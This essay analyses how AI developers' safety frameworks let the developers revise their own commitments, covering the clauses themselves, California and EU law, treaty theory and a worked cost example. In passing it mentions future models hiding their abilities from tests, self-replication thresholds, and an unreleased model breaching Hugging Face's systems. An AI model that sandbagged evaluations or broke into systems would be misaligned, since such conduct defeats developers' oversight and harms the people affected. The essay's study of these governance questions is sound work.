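# Revision clauses in AI safety frameworks: room to adapt or a way out of commitments

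## What is an AI safety framework, and why does it contain a revision clause?

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will keep the risk of catastrophe from its most capable models at an acceptable level. The developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and states what protections it will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. There is no agreed threshold for how large a catastrophe must be. The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024)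 sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and notes that each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. The frameworks were voluntary promises, but the European Union and California have since given them some legal force, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how the twelve developers change their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five large developers with fuller frameworks as legal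 deadlines approached, but finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because some lack quantitative thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

All twelve frameworks contain a revision clause, meaning some provision on when, why and how the developer reviews or changes the framework, and who does so. By contrast, METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of the twelve, and conditions for halting development in eight.

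### How a conditional commitment works

The core of most frameworks is a set of promises that the developer will take certain measures if a model is found to have a certain capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these "if-then commitments". A complete commitment has four parts: a capability threshold (the level of dangerous ability that triggers the commitment), an evaluation that shows whether a model has reached it, a safeguard that the developer must then have in place, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing.

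Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2, one level below ASL-3. One way for a model to reach ASL-3 was to show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help, with the threshold set at a 50 percent success rate across a listed set of tasks. Anthropic promised to test its models for the next level's abilities every three months and whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in training methods, so it rises when either the methods or the computers improve. ASL-3 required security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would probably fail to steal the model's weights (the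 numbers that make up a trained model), and that a state could steal them only at significant expense. If a model reached the ASL-3 threshold before Anthropic had built that security, Anthropic would pause training.

A developer can't test a model continuously, so the model might pass the danger level between two tests. Anthropic therefore set its tests to trigger early, with a roughly sixfold buffer in effective compute between the trigger and the level that worried it. A model that falls just short of the trigger at one check will have four times as much effective compute at the next. That is still within the buffer, so the test should catch it with a factor of about 1.5 to spare. This works only if the estimate of the buffer is right, and in 2023 it was largely a guess.

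Suppose, to make up some figures, that a model in training scores 35 percent on the tasks at one check and 55 percent at the next. At 35 percent, Anthropic can keep its promise to pause just by testing again later. At 55 percent, the model has met the condition and the commitment *binds*, meaning that Anthropic must give something up to keep it. If Anthropic has already hardened its security, it gives up only the money that security requires, and training continues. If it hasn't, it must stop training its most advanced model until the security engineers finish, while competitors carry on. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two, and it undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

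Commitments of this general type have since constrained developers. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several developers announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. Some of those models went on sale with those safeguards in place. Because a framework can place a real burden on the developer that wrote it, the developer has a reason to care about its exact wording when test results come in.

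### Why developers wrote the first frameworks to be revised

Biosafety levels apply to pathogens that already exist, but Anthropic was writing rules for models that did not yet exist, and called this "building the airplane while flying it". It described in some detail ASL-3, which it thought the next generation of models might reach. For ASL-4 it offered about a page of early guesses, including that such a model might be able to replicate and gather resources in the real world indefinitely, and warned that the final definition would probably look quite different.

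Like the thresholds, the tests were unsettled. Anthropic called the design of dangerous-capability evaluations "a nascent area of research" and conceded that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may fail a test of dangerous knowledge even though it has that knowledge. A future model might recognise the test and hide its abilities, which is one reason Anthropic expected a reliable ASL-4 evaluation to be hard to build.

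OpenAI (2023) was just as frank three months later, in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It called the document "living", described its risk thresholds as speculative, and wrote that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Any team could propose a change by submitting new text with the evidence for and against it. OpenAI's leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

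Anthropic rejected the alternative of defining every level in advance because it thought the definitions would almost certainly not last. I think few people who have read the 2023 guesses would disagree.

Its solution, which it called iterative commitments, was to define the present level and the next one now, and to promise to define each further level before training models that reach the one below it. Rules would then always exist for the next model, but never for the one after that.

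A framework designed this way has to change to work, and the frameworks have changed a lot. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of the documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Alaga and colleagues consider regular revision a strength in a framework, since a policy that isn't updated for new findings about risk will protect against the wrong things.

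Governments accepted the same reasoning at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committing to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay within them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The preamble says that the signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", "given the evolving state of the science", and that they will disclose any changes, "including their reasons, through public updates".

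That sentence on updating covers the signatories' approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the fourth, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy. A signatory that changes its approach to halting has therefore committed to explaining the change publicly. The text does not limit the direction of the change or require the explanation to come before the change takes effect.

### Five kinds of revision provision

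Developers talk about updating their frameworks in provisions that serve quite different purposes. A *calendar review* is a promise to review the framework at fixed intervals. Among the clauses that METR collected, OpenAI and Amazon promise a review at least once a year, and Microsoft promises to discuss possible improvements every six months. A *triggered review* follows a stated event, such as an incident or new evidence. Google DeepMind, for example, commits to updating ahead of its yearly schedule if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its framework has become inadequate. Both promises require someone to reread the framework but don't determine what that person should conclude, so a developer that reviews on time can keep them whether it changes nothing or removes half the safeguards.

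A *completion duty* is a promise to write a missing part of the framework before development or deployment goes further. For example, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has made a looser promise. It will define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches the current one, but it has not expressly committed to halting work in the meantime.

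An *amendment power* is the developer's general right to change its framework at any time. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the board of directors held this power. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, and Anthropic had to publish each change before acting on it.

Finally, a *competitor clause* lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI added one in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Another company's conduct triggers the clause, even if the developer's own model is as dangerous as before. In 2023, Anthropic had taken the opposite position on ordinary competition, refusing to treat its own models as safer merely because other companies' language models posed the same danger, because it feared a "race to the bottom". It did reserve a "substantial loosening"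 for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and promised to consult governments first.

The completion duty and the amendment power both lead to a new version of the document, but the amendment power can remove the limits that the completion duty imposes. Suppose that an Anthropic model had come close to ASL-3 under the 2023 rules with the next level still unwritten. Anthropic could not have resumed training until it had defined that level, updated the policy and put the required containment measures in place. But the board could instead have used the amendment power to approve a new version without the duty to define the next level. Once Anthropic had published that version, training could have resumed, and every step would have followed the policy's own procedure.

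A completion duty also has a weakness unrelated to amendment, because the developer writes the missing part itself. The duty controls when work may continue, but a company in a hurry could meet it with a vague or lenient definition. The company would still have to publish that definition, and critics could compare it with what came before.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to revise it even after a commitment to pause training had taken effect. If a model triggered a test and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious and confirmed that the model was not close to the next level of risk, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. A developer with immature tests needs some provision like this, because a false alarm would otherwise stop a training run for no benefit. But Anthropic,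 which would want to resume training, would also judge whether the alarm was false.

Microsoft illustrates the difficulty when it acknowledges, in the text that METR reproduces, that advances in evaluation and risk mitigation may "lead to additional requirements" or "remove the need for existing requirements". For example, researchers might discover that models can help attackers in a way nobody had considered, and Microsoft could add the new risk to its framework along with a test for it. Or a model might reach the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons a few weeks before its launch, when the work needed to bring the risk down before release would take months. Microsoft's staff could then conclude that one of the required safeguards is no longer necessary, and the company could delete the requirement and launch on time.

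The sentence permits both changes, and the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews both. The autumn deletion may be correct, because better defences elsewhere can make a safeguard redundant. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 for that reason. The timing doesn't prove bad faith either, since engineers may learn that a safeguard is unnecessary only when they first have to build it, though that is also when the company has most to gain from dropping it.

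## What do developers' clauses and the law require when a framework is changed?

Anthropic can put a new version of its safety framework into effect on the day it publishes it. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose a change, and the board of directors approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in a changelog. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to publish a change before acting on it, so outsiders may no longer get advance notice. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

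The board must consult the trust on these changes, but the trust cannot veto them. It has more power over some decisions made under the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether their benefits justify them. If a decision to go ahead depends largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the report. But the board could delete that requirement from the policy after only consulting the trust. The trust also has some influence through its role in choosing directors, but this works much more slowly than a vote on the text would.

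Anthropic sets no interval for reviewing the policy, but promises to update it continually. About once a year, it also promises to commission an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Because that check covers only procedure, the reviewer would have no reason to object if Anthropic weakened the policy with the board's approval and published the change on time. Employees can report breaches anonymously, but a properly adopted change to a rule isn't a breach.

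Anthropic comes closest to a rule against weakening commitments for convenience in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals separate from its policy. Anthropic says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. This applies only to the goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and the policy has no equivalent. The goals are easy to check because *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each one that Anthropic has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal from February 2026 was to build an in-house method that would match everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined at finding ways around its safeguards. The archive records the original text, the target date of 1 January 2027 and the completion date of 6 October 2026.

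At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework. Senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has separate revision rules for some of its parts, including the list of three "Tracked Categories" of dangerous abilities that OpenAI tests models for: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI reviews this list "periodically or when we learn significant new information". To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

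Critics can check OpenAI's changes to the list against criteria like these. For example, OpenAI could not easily justify dropping cybersecurity on the grounds that rival models can already carry out attacks, because the test of newness excludes frontier AI from the comparison. But OpenAI keeps some discretion. If it finds that an ability presents a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide" to track it.

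OpenAI's framework also contains a completion duty. If a model reaches Critical, the higher of two thresholds, in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As with other completion duties, the developer writes the missing standard itself. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity, so the duty is no longer hypothetical.

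### Six developers compared

The table lists the newest version of each framework that Zhu had collected by September 2026. The review promises for Google DeepMind and Meta come from their previous versions, and xAI's comes from its first draft.

| Developer | Newest version | Promise to review or update | Published account of the latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Continual updates | Changelog and redline |
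| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | At least once a year | Itemised changelog |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 2026 | Once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework inadequate | Itemised changelog |
| Meta | 2, 2026 | Updates as the technology develops | Itemised changelog |
| Microsoft | 2026 | At least every twelve months | Itemised changelog |
| xAI | June 2026 | A new version within three months of the February 2025 draft | None |

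Anthropic has no fixed interval, yet it has revised its framework more often than any of the others.

The column on published accounts shows a larger difference. Anthropic's redlines go beyond its clause, which promises only a record of the differences. Anthropic has published a redline for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0 of February 2026, which was a complete rewrite. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and links to a separate explanation. The entry for version 3.4 lists five changes and gives reasons for several of them, which lets readers judge those reasons for themselves. Under one change, the unredacted Risk Report must go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic explained that some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

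Microsoft names the officer who reviews changes to its framework. Responsibility for changes is harder to identify at Google DeepMind. Zhu records that version 3.0 of its framework replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". If a later version removes a safeguard, outsiders may not know which body to ask about it.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

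Some developers have provisions that let them change safeguards without issuing a new version of the framework. The clearest example is OpenAI's competitor clause, which applies when a rival's model is at the High or Critical level. OpenAI has said it would confirm that the risks had really changed before relaxing a safeguard, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI alone judges whether it has met these conditions.

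Google DeepMind's framework has a looser provision, which according to Zhu has let the company consider *marginal risk* in deployment decisions since version 3.0. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already make possible. For example, a model that could help someone build a weapon has a low marginal risk if a competitor already sells a model that can do the same.

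Anthropic's commitments on competitors look like the opposite, because they add duties. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of protection, delaying if it has to. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

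If Anthropic has a highly capable model and one careless rival is about to finish one too, Anthropic is no longer clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful, so neither of its commitments to delay applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, but it has not promised to. A careless rival can therefore end Anthropic's duty to delay, much as it can allow OpenAI to relax a safeguard. Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That may be right, but the arrangement also means that outsiders need to know about Anthropic's competitors, and what Anthropic believes about them, to work out what it has promised.

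None of these adjustments would appear in a changelog, because they don't change the framework's text. Anthropic partly makes up for this through its Risk Reports. If it finds that the industry's overall risk is high and relies on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision.

### Have developers kept to their schedules?

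xAI missed its deadline. On 10 February 2025 the company, which Elon Musk founded, published a draft framework and said that it planned to release an updated version within three months. That gave it until 10 May. The next full version appeared in August, about three months late. A completed framework matters more than a punctual one, but in the meantime xAI was developing and selling models with only a draft in place. xAI has since revised the document in December 2025 and June 2026. Zhu found no published account of any of its revisions.

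Google DeepMind has done better. It has published four versions since May 2024, never more than a year apart.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise, made in April 2025, to review its framework at least once a year. The first review was due by April 2026, but on 1 September 2026 OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version. It may have reviewed the document on time and decided not to change it, and the promise doesn't require it to publish the result or announce that a review took place. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a developer has kept to this kind of schedule.

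Two events in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to revise its framework. One of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was already under way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. Almost six weeks later, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was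 still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

Before the new text was ready, OpenAI began requiring automated monitoring whenever it trained or tested a model with tools, if the model was at least as capable as one called Sol. From 7 August it also monitored all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A developer can make such changes quickly because stricter conduct doesn't violate a more lenient framework, but it has to change the framework before doing less than the text requires, or it breaks its commitment.

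In February 2026, Microsoft changed its review schedule from every six months to at least every twelve months and explained the change as alignment with regulation. California and the EU Code of Practice do both ask for a review about once a year, but that is a minimum, and Microsoft could have continued every six months. A legal minimum can in this way become the norm and replace a more demanding promise. Microsoft may not have lost much, since one serious annual assessment could be worth more than two discussions. But when models improve as fast as they did in 2026, a framework can become badly outdated in the extra six months.

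In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests for dangerous abilities from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been testing more thoroughly. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Unlike a promise to review a document, the testing deadline was precise enough for Anthropic to measure how late it was.

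### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and decides when to update the document.

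The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

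SB 53 prevents a developer from weakening its published framework and keeping the new version unpublished indefinitely. It doesn't require anyone to approve the change, and it sets no standard for a good justification, so a developer could justify dropping a safeguard by writing that its competitors don't offer it. The law also doesn't define a material modification or, as Zhu points out, require the developer to list each commitment it has changed. A justification can explain the purpose of a revision in general terms and leave readers to find the details. Zhu found no decrease in undisclosed changes after the law took effect.

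In the June 2026 revision of xAI's framework, Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened or removed a commitment, and found no explanation of them from xAI. It is unclear whether xAI breached its legal duty to publish a justification within 30 days, because Zhu's test of materiality applies to single commitments, whereas the law refers to a modification of the framework as a whole. The count is still a good reason for the attorney general to ask questions.

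The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they are complying by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on frameworks, and Meta refused to sign.

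Under the Code, a signatory must assess its framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The assessment must cover whether the framework is adequate and whether the signatory has followed it. Each update must have a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and the signatory must send the update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

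This gives a regulator much faster notice than California's 30 days, although still after the decision. The public may see less, because the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risk. The Code also allows the changelog to be brief. With an entry such as "made safeguard requirements more flexible", a reader would know roughly how the document changed but not which requirement no longer applies. The AI Office could find out by comparing the two versions, since it has both.

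New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act drops that prohibition and largely adopts California's approach, in which the developer publishes its own framework and has to follow it. This matters for revision clauses because a developer could not have escaped the original prohibition by rewriting its framework, since the prohibition was in the statute.

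Illinois SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company had ignored a safeguard, which readers of its website could not. But the auditor may have nothing to report if the company had already deleted the safeguard from its framework. Zhu notes that outside auditors who work from the current text accept every undisclosed change as part of their new baseline. Auditors would catch more if they also compared the framework with the version in force a year earlier.

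The federal government may try to displace these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal law that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. Blocking or overriding one would take a successful lawsuit or an act of Congress, and until then developers have to comply with the state laws in force.

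### Can a developer lawfully weaken its framework to avoid breaking it?

In California, a developer can probably drop a commitment without breaking the law, as long as it changes its framework before it acts. Suppose a company's framework requires outside experts to attack a model's safeguards for six weeks before release, and the company wants to launch next Monday. If it launches without the test, it violates its framework and faces a penalty. If it adopts a new version on Friday that makes the test optional, it can launch on Monday in compliance with that version. It has until about four weeks after the launch to publish the new version and explain the change.

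The attorney general could challenge this in some ways. SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. If the company left the old version on its website and told customers on Monday that it followed its published policy, it would risk violating that rule. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and misdescribing those assessments would create further legal risk. The company could avoid both risks by publishing the new version on Friday.

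A later amendment should not excuse an earlier breach either. If the company launched on Monday and changed the framework on Tuesday, it would still have broken the rules that applied on Monday. Because the order matters, the law may encourage a developer to amend its framework when it sees that a commitment is about to constrain it.

The law expressly provides for material modifications and lets the developer publish them afterwards. The legislature evidently expected frameworks to change, and it did not limit the direction of the change. One could argue that a court should still not let a last-minute edit defeat the duty to comply, because that would make the duty nearly worthless. But a court that wanted to block the Friday amendment would need a basis outside these provisions.

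It might find one in the developer's own revision clause. Because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its framework, it also gives legal force to any amendment procedure in the framework. If the company had promised 60 days' public notice before any weakening took effect, the Friday amendment would breach that promise, and the Monday launch would breach the old testing rule, which would arguably still be in force. The company could repeal the notice requirement, but only after giving 60 days' notice of the repeal. California law therefore allows a developer to bind itself in this way but doesn't require it to. Anthropic's present wording, which allows publication on the effective date, would add very little delay.

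Developers can also avoid the issue by keeping their voluntary promises in one document and their legal obligations in another. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In one of these, its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, according to Zhu. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework about thirteen months after version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Separating the documents can be innocent, since a company may want to promise more than the law demands without risking a penalty every time it falls short.

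But this may leave a company free to weaken its better-known policy without triggering the statutory duty to justify the change. Critics who want to know which promises the attorney general can enforce have to read the compliance document, and its history may be incomplete. Zhu found that the changelog of Anthropic's compliance framework described four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had removed the first three from its site. Readers therefore could not check the changelog against the earlier versions.

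A developer can also lawfully relax a safeguard under a competitor clause. If OpenAI did so because a rival had released a similar model without one, and met its own conditions, it would be complying with its framework. It would not have modified the document, so it would seem to owe no justification under the 30-day rule, although its own clause would still require a public acknowledgement. A developer that writes more flexibility into its framework at the start will need to amend it less often.

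In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever a company's framework says. If the same company deleted its testing requirement on Friday, it would no longer be breaking its own rule on Monday, but the AI Office could still ask how it knew that the model's risks were acceptable without the test. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A breach of this duty would be harder to prove than a missed six-week test, because the Commission and the company could argue for years about whether the model's remaining safeguards were good enough.

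## When does the power to revise improve a commitment, and when does it empty it?

Developers wrote their first frameworks to be revised because they expected to get some of the rules wrong. For example, a developer might promise to filter every chemistry question, only to find that the filter blocks thousands of students and misses the real danger, a model's ability to guide laboratory work from photographs. If the developer couldn't change the rule, it would have to keep a useless filter.

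But if a developer can rewrite a promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep, other people have little reason to rely on it.

### What treaties gain from renegotiation

States often sign treaties without knowing how the gains will divide between them. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models two states choosing between one long agreement and a short one that they renegotiate when it expires. The more uncertain they are about the gains, the more the short agreement is worth, because they can use what they learn to correct the terms. But if outcomes vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which Koremenos calls noise, the states learn little from the first agreement and renegotiation is worth less.

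Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members gave it an initial term of 25 years, with review conferences during that term, and extended it indefinitely in 1995. By then some early worries had proved groundless, such as the fear that the treaty would obstruct European integration.

AI developers face a lot of uncertainty and noise. Several years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that a safeguard works, since there might have been no catastrophe anyway. Developers can learn much faster about things they can measure often, such as how many misuse attempts get past a filter. Koremenos's argument is therefore a stronger case for revising the filter than for revising defences against a kind of theft that nobody has yet attempted.

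The prospect of renegotiation can also persuade states to sign. Koremenos (2005) argues in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that states may refuse to commit if they expect circumstances to change what they gain. In a random sample of agreements, those made under greater uncertainty were more likely to have a fixed duration.

For example, the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries whose production was growing fast wanted room to expand. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that this dispute would have been intractable if the agreement had not had a fixed term. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the first agreement to 30.8 percent under the last. A series of short agreements kept the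 countries cooperating for about 25 years.

Brazil had agreed to each set of quotas for a fixed period and needed the other members' agreement to replace them. A developer that can amend its own framework needs nobody else's consent, so it never has to accept a revision as unwelcome as the cut in Brazil's quota. Koremenos's work is a good argument for promises that last a fixed time and are then renegotiated, but it gives much less support to promises that one party can change whenever it likes.

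### Why honest people break good plans

The classic argument against leaving decisions open comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagine a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people do build there, the government's best option is to pay for dams to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Everyone would have been better off if the government could have credibly refused in advance.

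Patents pose the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, society gains most by letting everyone copy it. But if a government always allowed this, people would soon invent less.

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*: the plan that is best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. In simplified form, let *p* be a policy that the government will choose later, *x* what people do beforehand, and *S* the welfare of society. The full effect of the policy on welfare is

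dS/dp = ∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp)

The last term of the sum is the change in welfare that occurs because people foresee *p* and adjust *x*. A government planning in advance would count this effect. But when it chooses *p*, people have already acted, so it considers only the direct effect, ∂S/∂p. It therefore picks a different policy from the one it should have promised, unless expectations don't affect behaviour or the change in behaviour doesn't affect welfare.

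Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers don't have to be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out how surprising it was that they found a problem even in a society of identical households. Complaints about a greedy ruler, or about a government whose citizens want different things, are easy to understand.

If managers at an AI developer expect to be able to relax a safeguard requirement later, they have less reason to pay for the safeguard early, and the model is then ready before the safeguard is. By that time the company has spent the training budget and customers are waiting, so an honest executive could conclude that relaxing the requirement is the best option left. The same executive might have agreed a year earlier that the company should never get into that position.

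Kydland and Prescott propose simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that Congress could pass rules for economic policy that take effect only after two years. Two years would be far too long for AI, because developers would release several generations of models in that time. But a shorter delay could work if it were longer than the time between a developer realizing that a commitment will constrain it and the commitment doing so. For example, if amendments took six months to come into force, a developer that saw a problem coming three months ahead couldn't amend the commitment in time to avoid it.

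### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A safeguard costs 10. There is a 70 percent chance that it is sound and averts harm worth 20, for a net gain of 10, and a 30 percent chance that it has a design flaw and averts harm worth only 2, for a net loss of 8. The developer finds out which is true before the safeguard is due.

The developer pays the safeguard's full cost of 10 but bears only a quarter of any harm, so a sound safeguard saves it 5 and a flawed one saves it 0.5. Both savings are less than the cost, so the developer wants to drop the safeguard in both cases, and outsiders can't infer from its request whether the safeguard works.

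If the developer can revise freely, it drops the safeguard and society gains nothing. If it must keep the safeguard whatever happens, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6. The fixed rule is better, even though it wastes money 30% of the time.

Now suppose the developer can drop the safeguard only with a reviewer's approval. The reviewer blocks an unjustified request with probability *q* and approves a justified one with probability *r*. The expected gain is 7*q* − 2.4(1 − *r*). Society stands to gain 7 from keeping sound safeguards (0.7 × 10) and to lose 2.4 from keeping flawed ones (0.3 × 8).

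| Arrangement | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|
| Free revision | 0 |
| Review that is right half the time | 2.3 |
| Fixed rule | 4.6 |
| Review that is right 80 percent of the time | 5.12 |
| Perfect review | 7 |

If the reviewer is equally good at approving justified requests and blocking unjustified ones, review beats the fixed rule only when the reviewer is right more than about 74.5 percent of the time. Blocking unjustified requests matters almost three times as much as approving justified ones. For example, a reviewer that approves every justified request but blocks only 60 percent of the unjustified ones produces a gain of 4.2, less than the fixed rule does. Even when the reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, about 37 percent of the requests it approves are unjustified, because the developer makes many more unjustified requests than justified ones.

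These results depend heavily on how often safeguards turn out to be flawed. If half are flawed, the fixed rule is worth 1, and a reviewer needs to be right 56 percent of the time to beat it. If a tenth are flawed, the fixed rule is worth 8.2, and the reviewer needs to be right 92 percent of the time. Flexible frameworks therefore made more sense in 2023, when developers were largely guessing about future models, than they will once developers know which safeguards work. At that point, a developer should need a stronger case to drop a safeguard.

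The developer's share of the harm matters just as much. If the developer bore more than half, it would choose to keep sound safeguards and drop flawed ones, and free revision would achieve the full 7. A quarter is probably too high an estimate of its share, since a catastrophe that killed thousands of people could do far more damage than any company could pay for.

Freedom to make the framework stricter, by contrast, does no damage here, but it doesn't produce every safeguard worth having. A developer that bears a quarter of the harm will voluntarily add a safeguard that costs 10 only if it averts harm worth more than 40. Society then gains more than 30, so a reviewer would have no reason to object and could only delay the safeguard. But the developer will not add the safeguard if it averts harm worth between 10 and 40, even though society would benefit.

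A stricter filter may do more harm than good if it locks out legitimate biologists, which hurts both them and the developer. If a developer adds one safeguard and removes another in the same revision, the removal still needs review.

### A minimum standard with freedom above it

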